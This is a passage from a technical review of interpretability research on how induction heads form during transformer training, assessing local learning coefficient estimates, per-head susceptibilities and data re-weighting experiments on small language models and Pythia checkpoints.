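The collapse of the weights could explain why the LLC falls. Suppose one linear map feeds into another that has 64 outputs. If the first map stops using one of its output directions, 64 weights in the second no longer affect anything. Each contributed 1/2 to the LLC, so the LLC falls by 32. Real collapses are only approximate, and the normalisation between the maps complicates the calculation, so Hoogland and colleagues do not claim that the collapse accounts for the whole fall. But they can identify particular weights that stopped mattering in LR3 and LR4, which they cannot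 do for LM3.

They also compared the LLC with two measures of curvature, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace. Curvature rose with the LLC in the first part of LR2, began to fall at about 20,000 steps while the LLC was still rising, and started to rise again at about 120,000. By their count, the Hessian statistics reveal only one of the four stage boundaries, presumably the one at 126,000.

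This is good evidence that the LLC estimate measures more than curvature, but weaker evidence that the LLC is better at finding stages, because the comparison treats the LLC's own boundaries as the correct answers. The turn in curvature at 20,000 steps counts as a miss, although soon afterwards, at about 23,000 steps, the model stops getting better at using the later examples to refine its predictions. Someone who had started from the Hessian could have called this a stage boundary and reported that the LLC did not detect it.

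The regression model's stages are closely similar across five runs. The forms from essential dynamics match the stages less well. LR1 ends at 1,000 steps, but the nearest form is at 2,500, and another form falls in the middle of LR4. Using the same rule to divide a second model's training into stages counts in the account's favour by Kitcher's standard of unification. But each model needed its own sampler settings, and the theory did not predict the stages of either model.

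### How the claims changed

Hoogland and colleagues made their boldest claims about the stages in the first version of their paper. They wrote in the abstract that in-context learning emerges in "discrete developmental stages", and they described the stages as genuine. They compared them to the stages of developing cells, which are recognisable even though no two cells are alike. They also conjectured that development would remain simple on a large scale even in much bigger models.

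The same version describes the justification for its method as empirical and acknowledges that the method "goes beyond what is justified by the theoretical foundations". Its working hypothesis was that, at each boundary, *part* of the model is at a critical point for *part* of the data. This would explain how the theory could apply to weights that are not at a minimum of the whole loss. The study could not test this hypothesis because each of its two curves covered a whole model and all its data.

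*Loss landscape geometry reveals stagewise development of transformers*, by Wang, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, followed as a shorter workshop version. It kept the discrete stages and called the role of loss landscape geometry crucial. A later title used the word "Drives", which makes a causal claim, but the accompanying abstract proposed only that development is "deeply linked" to degeneracy.

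The title of the journal version, which drops the verb, matches the evidence better. In that version, Hoogland and colleagues write that establishing a causal link is beyond the scope of the paper and leave it to future work. They call their arguments connecting collapsed weights with degeneracy "suggestive" and, for now, only a source of intuition. They present the two models as case studies and do not claim that transformers with other designs or data will develop the same way.

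## Measurements on single attention heads and text patterns

An LLC estimate for a whole model gives one number per checkpoint, so it cannot show which part of the network changed. In LM3, the short stage in which the previous-token heads begin to form, the estimate fell by 1.57. A single head could have caused that fall, or the estimates for some heads could have risen while those for others fell further. Later work, much of it on the same two-layer model, measures single heads and particular kinds of text.

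### Restricting the LLC to a head or a kind of text

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, restrict the estimate in two ways. To measure one head, they hold all the other weights at their checkpoint values and let the sampler move only that head's. To measure one kind of text, such as code from GitHub, they use it in place of the training text, both to guide the sampler and to calculate the average loss. The quantity they are estimating is

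refined LLC = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0

where vol(t) is the volume of settings of the head's weights whose loss on the chosen text is within t of the checkpoint's.

The LLCs of separate heads need not add up to the LLC of the model. If two weights u and v affect the loss only through (u + v)², each has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is fixed, but the pair also has an LLC of 1/2 because a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other.

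Wang and colleagues estimated an LLC curve over training for each of the 16 heads. They then grouped the curves by similarity using k-means, which had no information about what the heads do. The groups matched the types of head that the researchers had identified in other ways. Two were previous-token heads, two were induction heads, and one was a current-token head, which attends almost entirely to the token it is on. They called the other 11 multigram heads because removing them mainly harms the prediction of common phrases. In the second layer, multigram heads with higher LLCs had memorised more phrases, while heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower LLCs. This fits the reading of the LLC as a measure of complexity.

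The head types were already known, so the match is only a check on the grouping. It also depends on the number of groups, which the k-means user must choose. The researchers could not sort the heads confidently from their final values alone and needed the whole curves. They call this use of training history developmental interpretability. The Hessian trace, a measure of curvature, also distinguishes the groups when restricted to single heads, so the separation is not unique to the LLC.

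### Two induction heads that form at different times

At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7 (layer and head, counting from zero), had almost the same refined LLC on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher values on code, where variable names and syntax often repeat, and multigram heads to have lower ones. Both predictions held, and 1:6 also had a much higher value on code than 1:7.

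The researchers inferred that head 1:6 had specialised in the repetitions typical of code. To test this, they removed each head in turn and looked at the tokens whose predictions worsened most. For 1:6, more of these tokens involved punctuation and special characters. The comparison relies on reading examples, but the intervention supported a difference that the refined LLC had suggested between two heads of the same known type.

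On code, the curve for 1:7 also turned and peaked several thousand steps before the one for 1:6. Wang and colleagues checked this delay with the ICL score. With 1:7 removed, the drop in the score coincided with the peak in 1:6's curve, and with 1:6 removed, it coincided with the peak in 1:7's curve. When they varied the weights of both heads together, the peak came at the end of the drop in the ordinary ICL score.

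LM4, the stage in which the induction heads form, therefore contains at least two events that both the whole-model curve and the ordinary ICL score merge into one. The prefix-matching score is calculated for each head separately, so it could in principle have shown the same delay. The researchers already knew that both were induction heads, but the order in which they formed was a new result. The result also means that the number of stages depends on how much of the network, and which text, the measurement includes.

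### A wider reorganisation around LM3

Wang and colleagues also found an unexpected circuit using the refined LLC. They used the predictions of a one-layer transformer as the data distribution, because such a model can only learn fairly simple phrases. Early in training, the heads' LLC values were similar on this distribution and on ordinary text. Around LM3, the values on this distribution began to fall below those on ordinary text, which the researchers interpreted as a relative loss of information about simple phrases.

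This was unsurprising for heads that later took on other jobs, but some first-layer multigram heads also showed it. One of them, 0:7, at first helped to complete words such as "transactions". By the end of training, it was helping a second-layer head, 1:5, to match brackets. To test the connection, the researchers disturbed only the signal that 1:5 receives from the first-layer multigram heads. This made predictions of nested brackets worse, starting at about the time the LLC curves had suggested. This is the paper's clearest case of a refined LLC leading to a previously unknown mechanism, but the mechanism concerns brackets rather than induction.

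It does affect the interpretation of LM3, though. At step 8,500, the end of that stage, the two future previous-token heads still helped predict simple phrases, so LM3 is not only the first half of the induction circuit. The fall in the whole-model estimate could partly reflect heads ceasing to predict simple phrases as the layers begin to work together, but that would not explain the similar fall in the one-layer model.

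The fall was also less stable than the original curve suggested. When Wang and colleagues repeated the whole-model estimate on different text, most of the curves kept the same broad shape. But the fall in LM3 flattened on children's stories, several human languages and programming languages. On other text it came earlier, at about steps 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. They think a slight increase in the sampler's nβ, to 30, is a more likely cause of these differences than the text. If they are right, a small change in settings can move this stage's boundaries or almost remove them.

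### Susceptibility as a response to new text

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how a head responds to individual tokens. They borrow the idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is how much a material's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field. Here the field is a small change in the data distribution. If q is the training distribution and q′ is another, such as legal text, the mixture is

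q_h = (1 − h)·q + h·q′

Raising h from zero shifts the Bayesian posterior around the checkpoint, and with it the average of any quantity φ that depends on the weights. The susceptibility of φ is the rate of that change:

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0

where ⟨φ⟩ is the posterior average of φ.

Nobody has to retrain the model to find this. The posterior weights each setting w by a factor exp(−nβ·L_h(w)), where L_h is the loss on the mixture. A small h multiplies that factor by about 1 − nβ·h·ΔL(w), where ΔL is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the old. After rescaling so that the posterior still sums to one, ⟨φ⟩ has changed by −nβ·h times the covariance of φ and ΔL. Dividing by nβ·h gives

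χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

so samples around the original checkpoint are enough.

To measure one head, φ is the rise in the overall loss when only that head's weights move. To measure one token y in its context x, the new text is that single continuation, and

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the overall loss. Suppose that the sampler draws only two settings. In one, the overall loss rises by 0.1 and the token's loss exceeds the overall loss by 1. In the other, these numbers are 0.3 and 2. The two averages are 0.2 and 1.5, and the average product is 0.35. The covariance is therefore 0.35 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.05, and the susceptibility is −0.05.

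A negative susceptibility means that disturbances to the head that hurt the model in general tend to hurt its prediction of this token more than most. Baker and colleagues say that the head then "expresses" the continuation, and they call a positive value "suppression". These words suggest a causal role that other tests have not confirmed. In the cases they show, susceptibilities had a negligible correlation with the effect on the same token of removing the same head. A preliminary comparison with the heads' direct effects on the output found no simple relation either. Baker and colleagues take the low correlations as a sign that the measure adds information.

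They say the method's main limitation is sampling quality. For single tokens, they used four chains of 100 draws with plain SGLD, the sampler that Hitchcock and Hoogland found inconsistent for individual heads in a four-layer model.

### How a table of tokens and heads picks out the induction circuit

Baker and colleagues took 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen text collections. For each layer, they made a table with a row for each token in its context and a column for each of the layer's eight heads. They rescaled the columns and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each of these directions, called a component, has a loading for every head and a score for every token.

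The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. All heads had similar loadings on it. Word endings tended to have positive susceptibilities, while word starts and spaces tended to have negative ones, so Baker and colleagues associate this component with dividing text into words.

The estimator may partly produce this component. Its formula averages ℓ − L over chains in which every weight moves, but takes the other averages over chains in which only the head's weights move. The estimate is therefore the head's own covariance with its sign reversed, plus an extra term. That term is the head's average rise in loss multiplied by how much more ℓ − L rises when the whole network is disturbed than when only the head is. If disturbing the whole network has a far larger effect, the multiplier will be nearly the same for all heads and will move their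 susceptibilities up or down together. Someone would need to measure this term before treating the first component as evidence about what individual heads do.

Induction appears in the second component. This component accounted for only 1.83% of the variation in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, although that is roughly two fifths of the variation the first component left unexplained. Baker and colleagues looked at the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many fitted each of six patterns. One was the induction pattern, in which a pair of tokens repeats and the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general text. Induction patterns dominated the negative end of the component, and word endings dominated the positive end.

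The two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads had positive loadings, and all the others had negative loadings. Repeated patterns have negative scores, which lower the susceptibility of heads with positive loadings. Compared with the rest of their layer, these five heads therefore lean towards expression on repeated patterns and away from it on word endings.

This component must have both positive and negative loadings because it is orthogonal to the first, which has nearly equal loadings on every head. The sign of a head's loading therefore shows how that head differs from the others, not whether it helps or hinders a prediction. On patent text, for example, susceptibilities for induction patterns shifted in the positive direction for both the second-layer multigram heads and the induction head 1:6, though less for 1:6.

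PCA did not force the positive group to consist of these heads. If the group had contained two second-layer heads chosen at random, the chance of getting both induction heads would have been 1 in 28. The result also held in four training runs, even though different heads do these jobs in each run. This is good evidence that the table contains information about the circuit.

PCA produced the grouping without labels for heads or tokens, but when Baker and colleagues interpreted it, they already knew which heads performed induction and had included induction among their six patterns. The match also depends on counting the current-token head as part of the induction circuit. The standard description of the circuit has no such head, and Wang and colleagues had written that they did not fully understand its role.

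Baker and colleagues ran a second analysis on all 16 heads across 29 training checkpoints. Its second component separated a previous-token head from the second-layer multigram heads. The induction heads loaded strongly only on the third component, which accounted for 1.63% of the variation. This supports a difference between induction and multigram heads, but the analysis does not group the whole circuit together.

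### Maps of the model at four points in training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) combined all 16 heads in a single table of per-token susceptibilities and followed it through training. The second component of this table mostly separates the first layer from the second. The previous-token and current-token heads still have the largest loadings in the first layer, and the induction heads have the least negative loadings in the second. The induction circuit therefore influences the component, but its heads can no longer be identified by the sign of their loadings, as they could when each layer had its own table.

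The paper's main tool is UMAP, which plots each token's list of 16 susceptibilities as a point on a map and generally places tokens with similar lists close together. UMAP can distort the distances between groups, so the researchers concentrated on large features. They coloured the points by type of token and drew maps near the ends of four stages.

| Step | Stage ending | Main features of the map |
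|---|---|---|
| 900 | LM1 | A thin band with the token types mixed together |
| 9,000 | LM3 | Word starts and word endings towards opposite ends, a separate cluster of spaces, and little order elsewhere |
| 17,500 | LM4 | A thicker band, with repeated patterns on one side and word endings on the other |
| 49,900 | LM5 | The same arrangement, with spaces projecting from the band like a fin |

Induction appears as the thickening during LM4. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second component's share of the variation among induction tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. The average susceptibility for induction patterns began to rise slowly at about step 2,000, then rapidly sometime before step 10,000. The composition scores similarly rise gradually before changing more sharply near the start of LM4.

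These maps support the timing of LM4 but provide little evidence about LM3. The researchers drew no map at step 6,500, where LM3 begins, so changes from LM2 and LM3 appear together. They also used known stages to choose the checkpoints and had already assigned a colour to induction. *Embryology of a Language Model* rightly presents this part as validation.

The fin is a better test of whether the method can find something new. It consists of spaces, newlines and similar tokens that follow other spacing tokens. The number of preceding spacing tokens generally increases outwards along the fin, in some cases into the hundreds. The cluster had separated from the main band by step 9,000, then rejoined it at one end by step 17,500 and at the other by the end of training. The map's overall arrangement was similar in all four runs.

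No one had predicted the fin, although the researchers had given spacing tokens their own colour. They suggest that the network has developed a way to count spaces, possibly using many heads, but they do not have a full mechanism. A simpler possible explanation is that another space becomes easier to predict as a run of spaces gets longer, which could change the susceptibilities without any counting. Removing heads that respond to the length of the run would help to decide between these explanations. One candidate from the 2024 study is head 0:0, which at step 8,500 spread its attention over the earlier single spaces in the text and later mostly stopped doing so. The fin may also be prominent partly because the tokenizer often leaves spaces as separate tokens.

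### Larger models

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied susceptibilities to Pythia-14M, a trained 14-million-parameter model. They collected 780,000 tokens in context, removed the component shared by all heads, and linked tokens with similar responses. They then searched for groups with many internal links and few links to other tokens. They found 510 clusters that they could interpret, such as words that introduce a logical conclusion, exponents in mathematics, and full stops in abbreviations.

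Half of these clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, so the match is not just a result of describing the same weights twice. The clusters also remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured susceptibilities in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This analysis is more exploratory than the work on the induction circuit, since no one supplied a list of clusters in advance. But the clusters are based on samples taken around a finished model, and for the growth of the induction circuit during training, *Towards Spectroscopy* cites the earlier results from the two-layer model.

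Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), at the University of California, Los Angeles, followed a large model through training. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, they examined all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-1B to study how it matches nested brackets, not how it performs induction. They first used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 components, each a single head or MLP layer. They then compared the effect of removing each component with the shape of the loss around its weights, so that the geometry was not used to choose the circuit it was supposed to confirm.

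Their main measure of shape was the trace of the Fisher information, which adds up how steeply the model's predictions change with each of a component's weights. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in this trace had a median rank correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing the component. The correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own history of effects with the typical history for the whole model. Most of the agreement therefore came from a trend shared across components, so it is weak evidence about when a particular component formed.

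Ji and colleagues also calculated the number of directions in which the predictions constrain the weights, which is close to what an LLC is meant to measure. Changes in this number had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in causal effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. They explain that circuit components grew stronger along directions that the predictions already constrained. If induction heads develop in the same way, they could become much more important while their LLC barely changes.

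Ji and colleagues also found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. With a spring strong enough to prevent this, the sampler's measurements reflected little except the spring. Ji and colleagues therefore restricted their own samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. Curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate there.

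Redundancy makes measurements on single heads even harder to interpret. The eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B can partly replace one another, so removing all of them together does far more harm than the summed harm from removing each one alone. The sum of their Fisher traces tracked the sum of the separate effects but not the joint effect. The two-layer model also has pairs of heads with similar functions, and an LLC measured one head at a time could miss what they do together.

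These results come from one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, ranking components by an LLC estimate gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit for natural text, so a different mechanism may partly explain the lower correlation.

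Their study is independent of Timaeus, the research organisation behind the refined LLC and susceptibility papers, but it does not replicate the induction results, because it uses a different model, a different circuit and mostly different measurements. The original researchers replicated the two-layer model runs themselves, and none of the work on larger models repeats the division of the induction circuit's formation into LM3 and LM4.

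Pythia's public checkpoints are also poorly suited to repeating it. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear in these models at around step 1,000, and the nearest saved checkpoints are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. A short stage like LM3 could begin and end between two of them. A proper test would need a new training run with more frequent checkpoints, each of which would be expensive to measure. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to calculate susceptibilities for every head of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at one checkpoint.

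## Experiments that change whether and when induction heads form

Measurements of ordinary training runs can show which changes happen together, but not which depend on the others. To test for dependence, several groups have intervened in training by altering the architecture, activations or data, and recorded whether induction heads formed earlier, later or not at all. Two of these experiments don't use singular learning theory, and they are a useful standard for judging one that does.

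### Induction in a single layer

Olsson and colleagues changed the attention heads so that a single layer could perform induction. In this design, the "smeared key" architecture, each head mixes neighbouring keys, so no earlier head has to supply the preceding token:

new key at position j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

The head learns a value s between 0 and 1. When s is near 0, the key at "urs" is almost entirely the key of the "D" before it, so a query for "D" matches the key at "urs".

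If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier. If other mechanisms contribute a lot, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In-context learning did form in the one-layer models, and earlier than usual in models with two or more layers. Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. In a large model, induction could produce a big improvement without being the whole mechanism, and the mechanism could change later in training.

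This experiment removes the need for previous-token heads without changing the data, so it is good evidence that needing those heads delays the phase change in ordinary models. The evidence is imperfect because every head gains access to the preceding token, which could help the model predict common phrases as well as repeated text.

The smeared-key experiment also suggests a test of the later two-stage account. Induction heads in a smeared-key model don't have to wait for previous-token heads. If previous-token heads cause the dip in the LLC estimate during LM3, the dip should shrink or disappear there. If the dip remained, it would need another cause.

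### Fixing activations during training

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) examined the parts of the circuit in more detail in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on a small artificial task. Each input contains two images, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the images. The model has to give the label that followed that image the first time. The task uses 50 images and five labels, paired at random in every input, so the model cannot succeed by memorising the pairs.

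The loss first settles at about 0.69 nats, the value for guessing between the two labels in the input. It then falls suddenly to almost zero as induction heads form, and accuracy reaches 99.99%. To find out why the fall is sudden, Singh and colleagues clamped chosen activations, holding them at their ideal values from the start of training while the rest of the network learned. They used a single second-layer head to keep the circuit simple.

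| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The first layer's whole contribution | Matching and copying | A sharper fall, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a fall of about 50,000 iterations |
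| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

They conclude that three parts interact. The first layer passes the preceding token forward, a second-layer head matches the query to the right key, and the same head copies the label to the output. Each part improves smoothly when the other two are in place, but when all three are learned together, the loss plateaus and then falls suddenly.

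A simplified version of their toy model shows why. Suppose training adjusts three numbers, a, b and c, to minimize the loss ½(1 − abc)², which is zero when their product is 1. Gradient descent then changes a at a rate of bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is only about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, the rate starts at 0.9 and a approaches 1 smoothly. Each part therefore learns slowly until the others have improved, and then all three speed up together.

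The division also accounts for some changes in timing. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, matching took longer to learn but copying did not. Increasing the number of labels slowed copying instead. Both changes delayed the sudden fall in loss. When they clamped only the first layer, both changes still affected the timing, and the two causes were hard to tell apart.

Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary training run, gave each one a perfect matching operation, and measured the loss. Copying seems to emerge suddenly by this measure, although it emerges smoothly when clamping leaves the network only copying to learn. Refined LLCs and prefix-matching scores also come from ordinary runs, so a sharp turn in one head's curve may reflect the state of the other heads.

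The results may not carry over exactly to text. In this task, the first-layer heads that do *not* attend to the previous token also matter, because they help with copying. When the researchers removed them but kept the second layer's attention fixed, accuracy fell to 34%. Forcing every first-layer head to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning. But supplying previous-token attention alone barely changed the shape of the loss curve, so the change in attention seen in LM3 may not be what delays LM4.

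### From susceptibilities to a change in the data

Wang and Murfet use singular learning theory to choose an intervention. They call the method patterning. It starts from the table of susceptibilities, χ, which has a row for each head and a column for each token in its context. Let dh be a list of small changes in the tokens' weight in the training data, and dμ the resulting changes in a property of each head. Apart from a constant factor,

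dμ = χ · dh

The property is the average rise in loss when only that head's weights vary, which is closely related to the head's LLC estimate.

To steer a model, they choose dμ and solve for dh. The language model has only 16 heads but a vast number of tokens, so many solutions exist, and they take the one with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose there is one head and two tokens, with susceptibilities of 3 and 4, and the goal is a change of 1. Raising the second token's weight by 0.25 would work. So would raising the weights by 0.12 and 0.16, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. The first solution has a sum of squares of 0.0625, and the second has 0.04, which is the smallest possible.

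With many heads, a singular value decomposition splits the table into separate links:

χ = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each uᵢ is a pattern across heads, each vᵢ is a pattern across tokens, and σᵢ is the strength of the link between them. All these patterns have length 1, the uᵢ are at right angles to one another, and so are the vᵢ. Changing the data along vᵢ therefore moves the heads along uᵢ, by σᵢ times as much. A change at right angles to every vᵢ does nothing, so the smallest solution contains none of it and has the form dh = Σ cᵢvᵢ. This moves the heads by Σ σᵢcᵢuᵢ. Setting that equal to the target gives cᵢ = (uᵢ · dμ)/σᵢ, and so

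dh = Σ (uᵢ · dμ / σᵢ) vᵢ

When σᵢ is small, the data must change a lot to have any effect, and a target outside the span of the uᵢ cannot be reached.

If the target is u₂, only one term remains, and dh = v₂/σ₂. Baker and colleagues had linked the second component to the induction circuit and to repeated patterns in text. Wang and Murfet therefore predicted that re-weighting tokens along v₂ would promote or suppress the circuit.

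### Re-weighting the language model's text

Wang and Murfet tested this on the two-layer language model. They scored each token on the second component and used the score to weight the token's loss in training. Tokens scoring below −2, which mostly complete repeated phrases, received a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4, depending on the condition. Tokens scoring above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between received intermediate weights. They trained four models in each condition.

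| Weight on selected tokens | Induction heads | Second component's share of variation (one model) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost entirely prevented | 0.98% |
| 1 | One, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Earlier and stronger | 2.88% |
| 4 | Earlier and stronger, often three | 2.16% |

The weight clearly affects whether the circuit forms, which is the kind of result Woodward's test requires. The component's share, in the last column, falls sharply at weight 0, but it is also lower at weight 4 than at weight 1, even though the models at weight 4 had more induction heads. It is therefore a poor measure of the circuit's strength.

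Previous-token scores followed much the same pattern as prefix-matching scores. Previous-token heads, the first half of the circuit, thus seem to depend partly on the same tokens as induction heads, the second half. This may be because previous-token heads become more useful once induction heads can read from them. That makes LM3 and LM4 harder to treat as independent events.

The intervention was not very selective at weight 0, where it also affected the susceptibilities for parts of words, word endings, numbers and opening brackets. On ordinary text, the loss was lowest at weight 1 and highest at weight 0, as one would expect when a model gets no training on a common pattern.

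Wang and Murfet calculated susceptibilities for only about 4,000 training steps' worth of text, then reused that text until about step 20,000. Repeating data can itself harm induction heads. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that overfitting to repeated data disproportionately damaged induction heads and the ability to copy text. In a two-layer model, a head that had memorised skip-trigrams seemed to replace the induction head entirely. All four conditions reused their text, so the repetition doesn't undermine the comparison between them, but it makes the baseline less like an ordinary run.

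The experiment also departs from the derivation, which covers only very small changes in the data around one set of weights. Wang and Murfet took the susceptibilities from the original trained model, then used them to make large changes to the training of new models from scratch. They also re-weighted only one end of v₂. So the theory supplied a ranking of tokens, and the results support that ranking much more than they support the equation. Computing the ranking took about 7.7 billion forward passes, or some 500 times the compute used to train the model.

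### Would counting repeats work as well?

A short program could find many of the same tokens with much less compute by checking whether each pair of adjacent tokens has already occurred in the passage. If up-weighting those repeated bigrams speeds up the circuit's formation just as much, susceptibilities are not needed for this purpose. Wang and Murfet report no such baseline in the paper or its appendices.

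They made two other changes, which they chose by looking at the map of the model, without solving for dh. One replaced runs of spaces with single spaces, which broke up the "fin" that spacing tokens form on the map. The other turned about half of all closing curly brackets into runs of up to 50, and a new fin appeared for brackets.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) made the missing comparison for weight 0 at a larger scale. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model and excluded from the loss every token that completed a repeated bigram, 31.7% of all tokens. They tested copying with sequences of random tokens, each repeated once. At step 5,000, the ordinary model completed 93.7% of them correctly and the altered model 13.3%. A control model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random scored 93.5%, so the drop in copying was due to which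 tokens they excluded.

During training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the altered model. That one head developed gradually, over about 1,800 steps. Six of the altered model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the probability of the correct token. Researchers can therefore suppress the circuit with a simple rule about repetition, without using singular learning theory.

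Suppression was incomplete, and part of what remained may date from random initialization. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score in later layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some untrained heads apparently match prefixes slightly once they receive information about the previous token.

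The same experiment bears on Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to few-shot learning. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks, most of which involve giving something like a country's capital after a few examples. The altered model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 20.6%. When no example in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed in the altered model. These abilities therefore don't require a strong, sudden burst of induction heads, though the weak induction heads that remained might still help.

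No one has published a matching test for weights 2 and 4, but in one experiment Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contained a repeated bigram, holding batch size and passage length fixed. Induction heads did not form when only 30% of passages had one. Above 30%, more repetition made prefix-matching scores rise faster once the rise had begun, but did not significantly change when it began. The estimated correlation between repetition and onset time was −0.64, in the direction of earlier formation, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect.

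The acceleration in the re-weighting experiment could reflect an earlier onset or a steeper slope, because a score that starts to rise at the same step but climbs more steeply will also look early. Aoyama and colleagues separate the two by fitting each curve with three straight segments, and someone could do the same for the 16 re-weighted models. The free energy formula predicts an earlier switch when induction is more useful, so an earlier onset would fit it better than a steeper slope.

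Aoyama and colleagues also generated text with controlled amounts of repetition and trained 60 models on it. They varied two quantities. Frequency is how often a token that has already occurred, followed by some different token, comes up again. Reliability is how often the same token then follows it as before. The fitted boundary for the formation of induction heads is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

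with heads forming above it. Reliability matters more than the number of repeats. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, induction heads formed. At a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, they did not, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated bigram in both cases. A head that copies is often wrong in the second kind of text, and training penalises it for that. Repetition is not sufficient either. If the next token did not depend at all on the current one in the process that generated the text, prefix-matching heads failed to form even at the highest settings.

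These findings suggest a simple reading of the loss weights in the language model. Suppose that an earlier continuation recurs 20% of the time. If successful repeats count four times as much in the loss as failed ones, they have the same influence as if repeats succeeded 50% of the time, since 0.8/(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.5. In the generated text with a frequency of 0.1, induction heads did not form at a reliability of 0.2 but did at 0.5. The comparison is rough, because re-weighting a loss is not quite the same as rewriting the text, but it gives a reason to expect the observed order of the four conditions without measuring degeneracy.

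A fair baseline would give repeated bigrams the same total extra weight as the tokens selected using susceptibilities, and would train the same number of models. The most useful tokens to test would be those on which susceptibilities and a simple count of repeats disagree. If the induction circuit formed earlier when tokens selected only by susceptibilities were up-weighted, that would be evidence that susceptibilities capture something about the data that counting repeats misses.

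### Choosing between two rules for parentheses

Wang and Murfet also tried patterning on a task where repetition is not the obvious answer. Small transformers learn to classify sequences of up to 40 parentheses as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order, such as "))((", so a model can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting. On the omitted sequences, models that check nesting have an accuracy near 1, and models that count have an accuracy near 0.

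This setting tests degeneracy better than induction does, because both rules can reach almost zero loss. The free energy formula then favours the solution with the lower LLC. To favour nesting, the new data should raise the LLC of the counting solution relative to that of the nesting solution.

The table χ now has two rows, one for each solution, and a column for each training sequence. If the rows are at right angles and have the same length, the general rule reduces to

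dh ∝ χ(counting) − χ(nesting)

The useful sequences are those with a large gap between the two susceptibilities. Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 sequences in 30 trained models and compared the three models closest to each rule. They looked for what the sequences with the largest gaps had in common, then generated more like them. "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" sequences have two more parentheses of one type than of the other, and their closing parentheses tend to appear before there are enough opening ones to match them.

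They trained 100 new models on each dataset, using ten random starts and ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Intended change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" | Rise for nesting | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Extra "almost equal" | Rise for counting | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

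The first intervention worked as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. The second shifted models towards nesting, but not in the way Wang and Murfet had intended. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation about very small changes. In both cases the models moved towards the rule whose LLC had fallen relative to the other rule's. This is encouraging, but with two datasets and two possible directions, the same agreement would occur by chance one time in four.

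The proportion of models that learn each rule is also hard to derive from the formula. With equal losses, the odds between the rules are roughly n raised to the power of the LLC gap, where n is the number of training sequences. Here n is 200,000, so a gap of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to one, and nearly every model should learn the same rule. On the original data, however, models trained in the ordinary way learned different rules depending on the random start and the order of the examples. Degeneracy may have influenced which rule they learned, but the Bayesian odds do not describe the outcome.

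There are simpler explanations too. An "almost nested" sequence looks correct until its last two tokens, so training on thousands of them may reward counting directly. These sequences are also rare, at about 0.5% of random sequences compared with 3.7% for the "almost equal" type. Wang and Murfet attribute the larger effect of the "almost nested" dataset to this rarity.

### Steering with a measure is not causation by degeneracy

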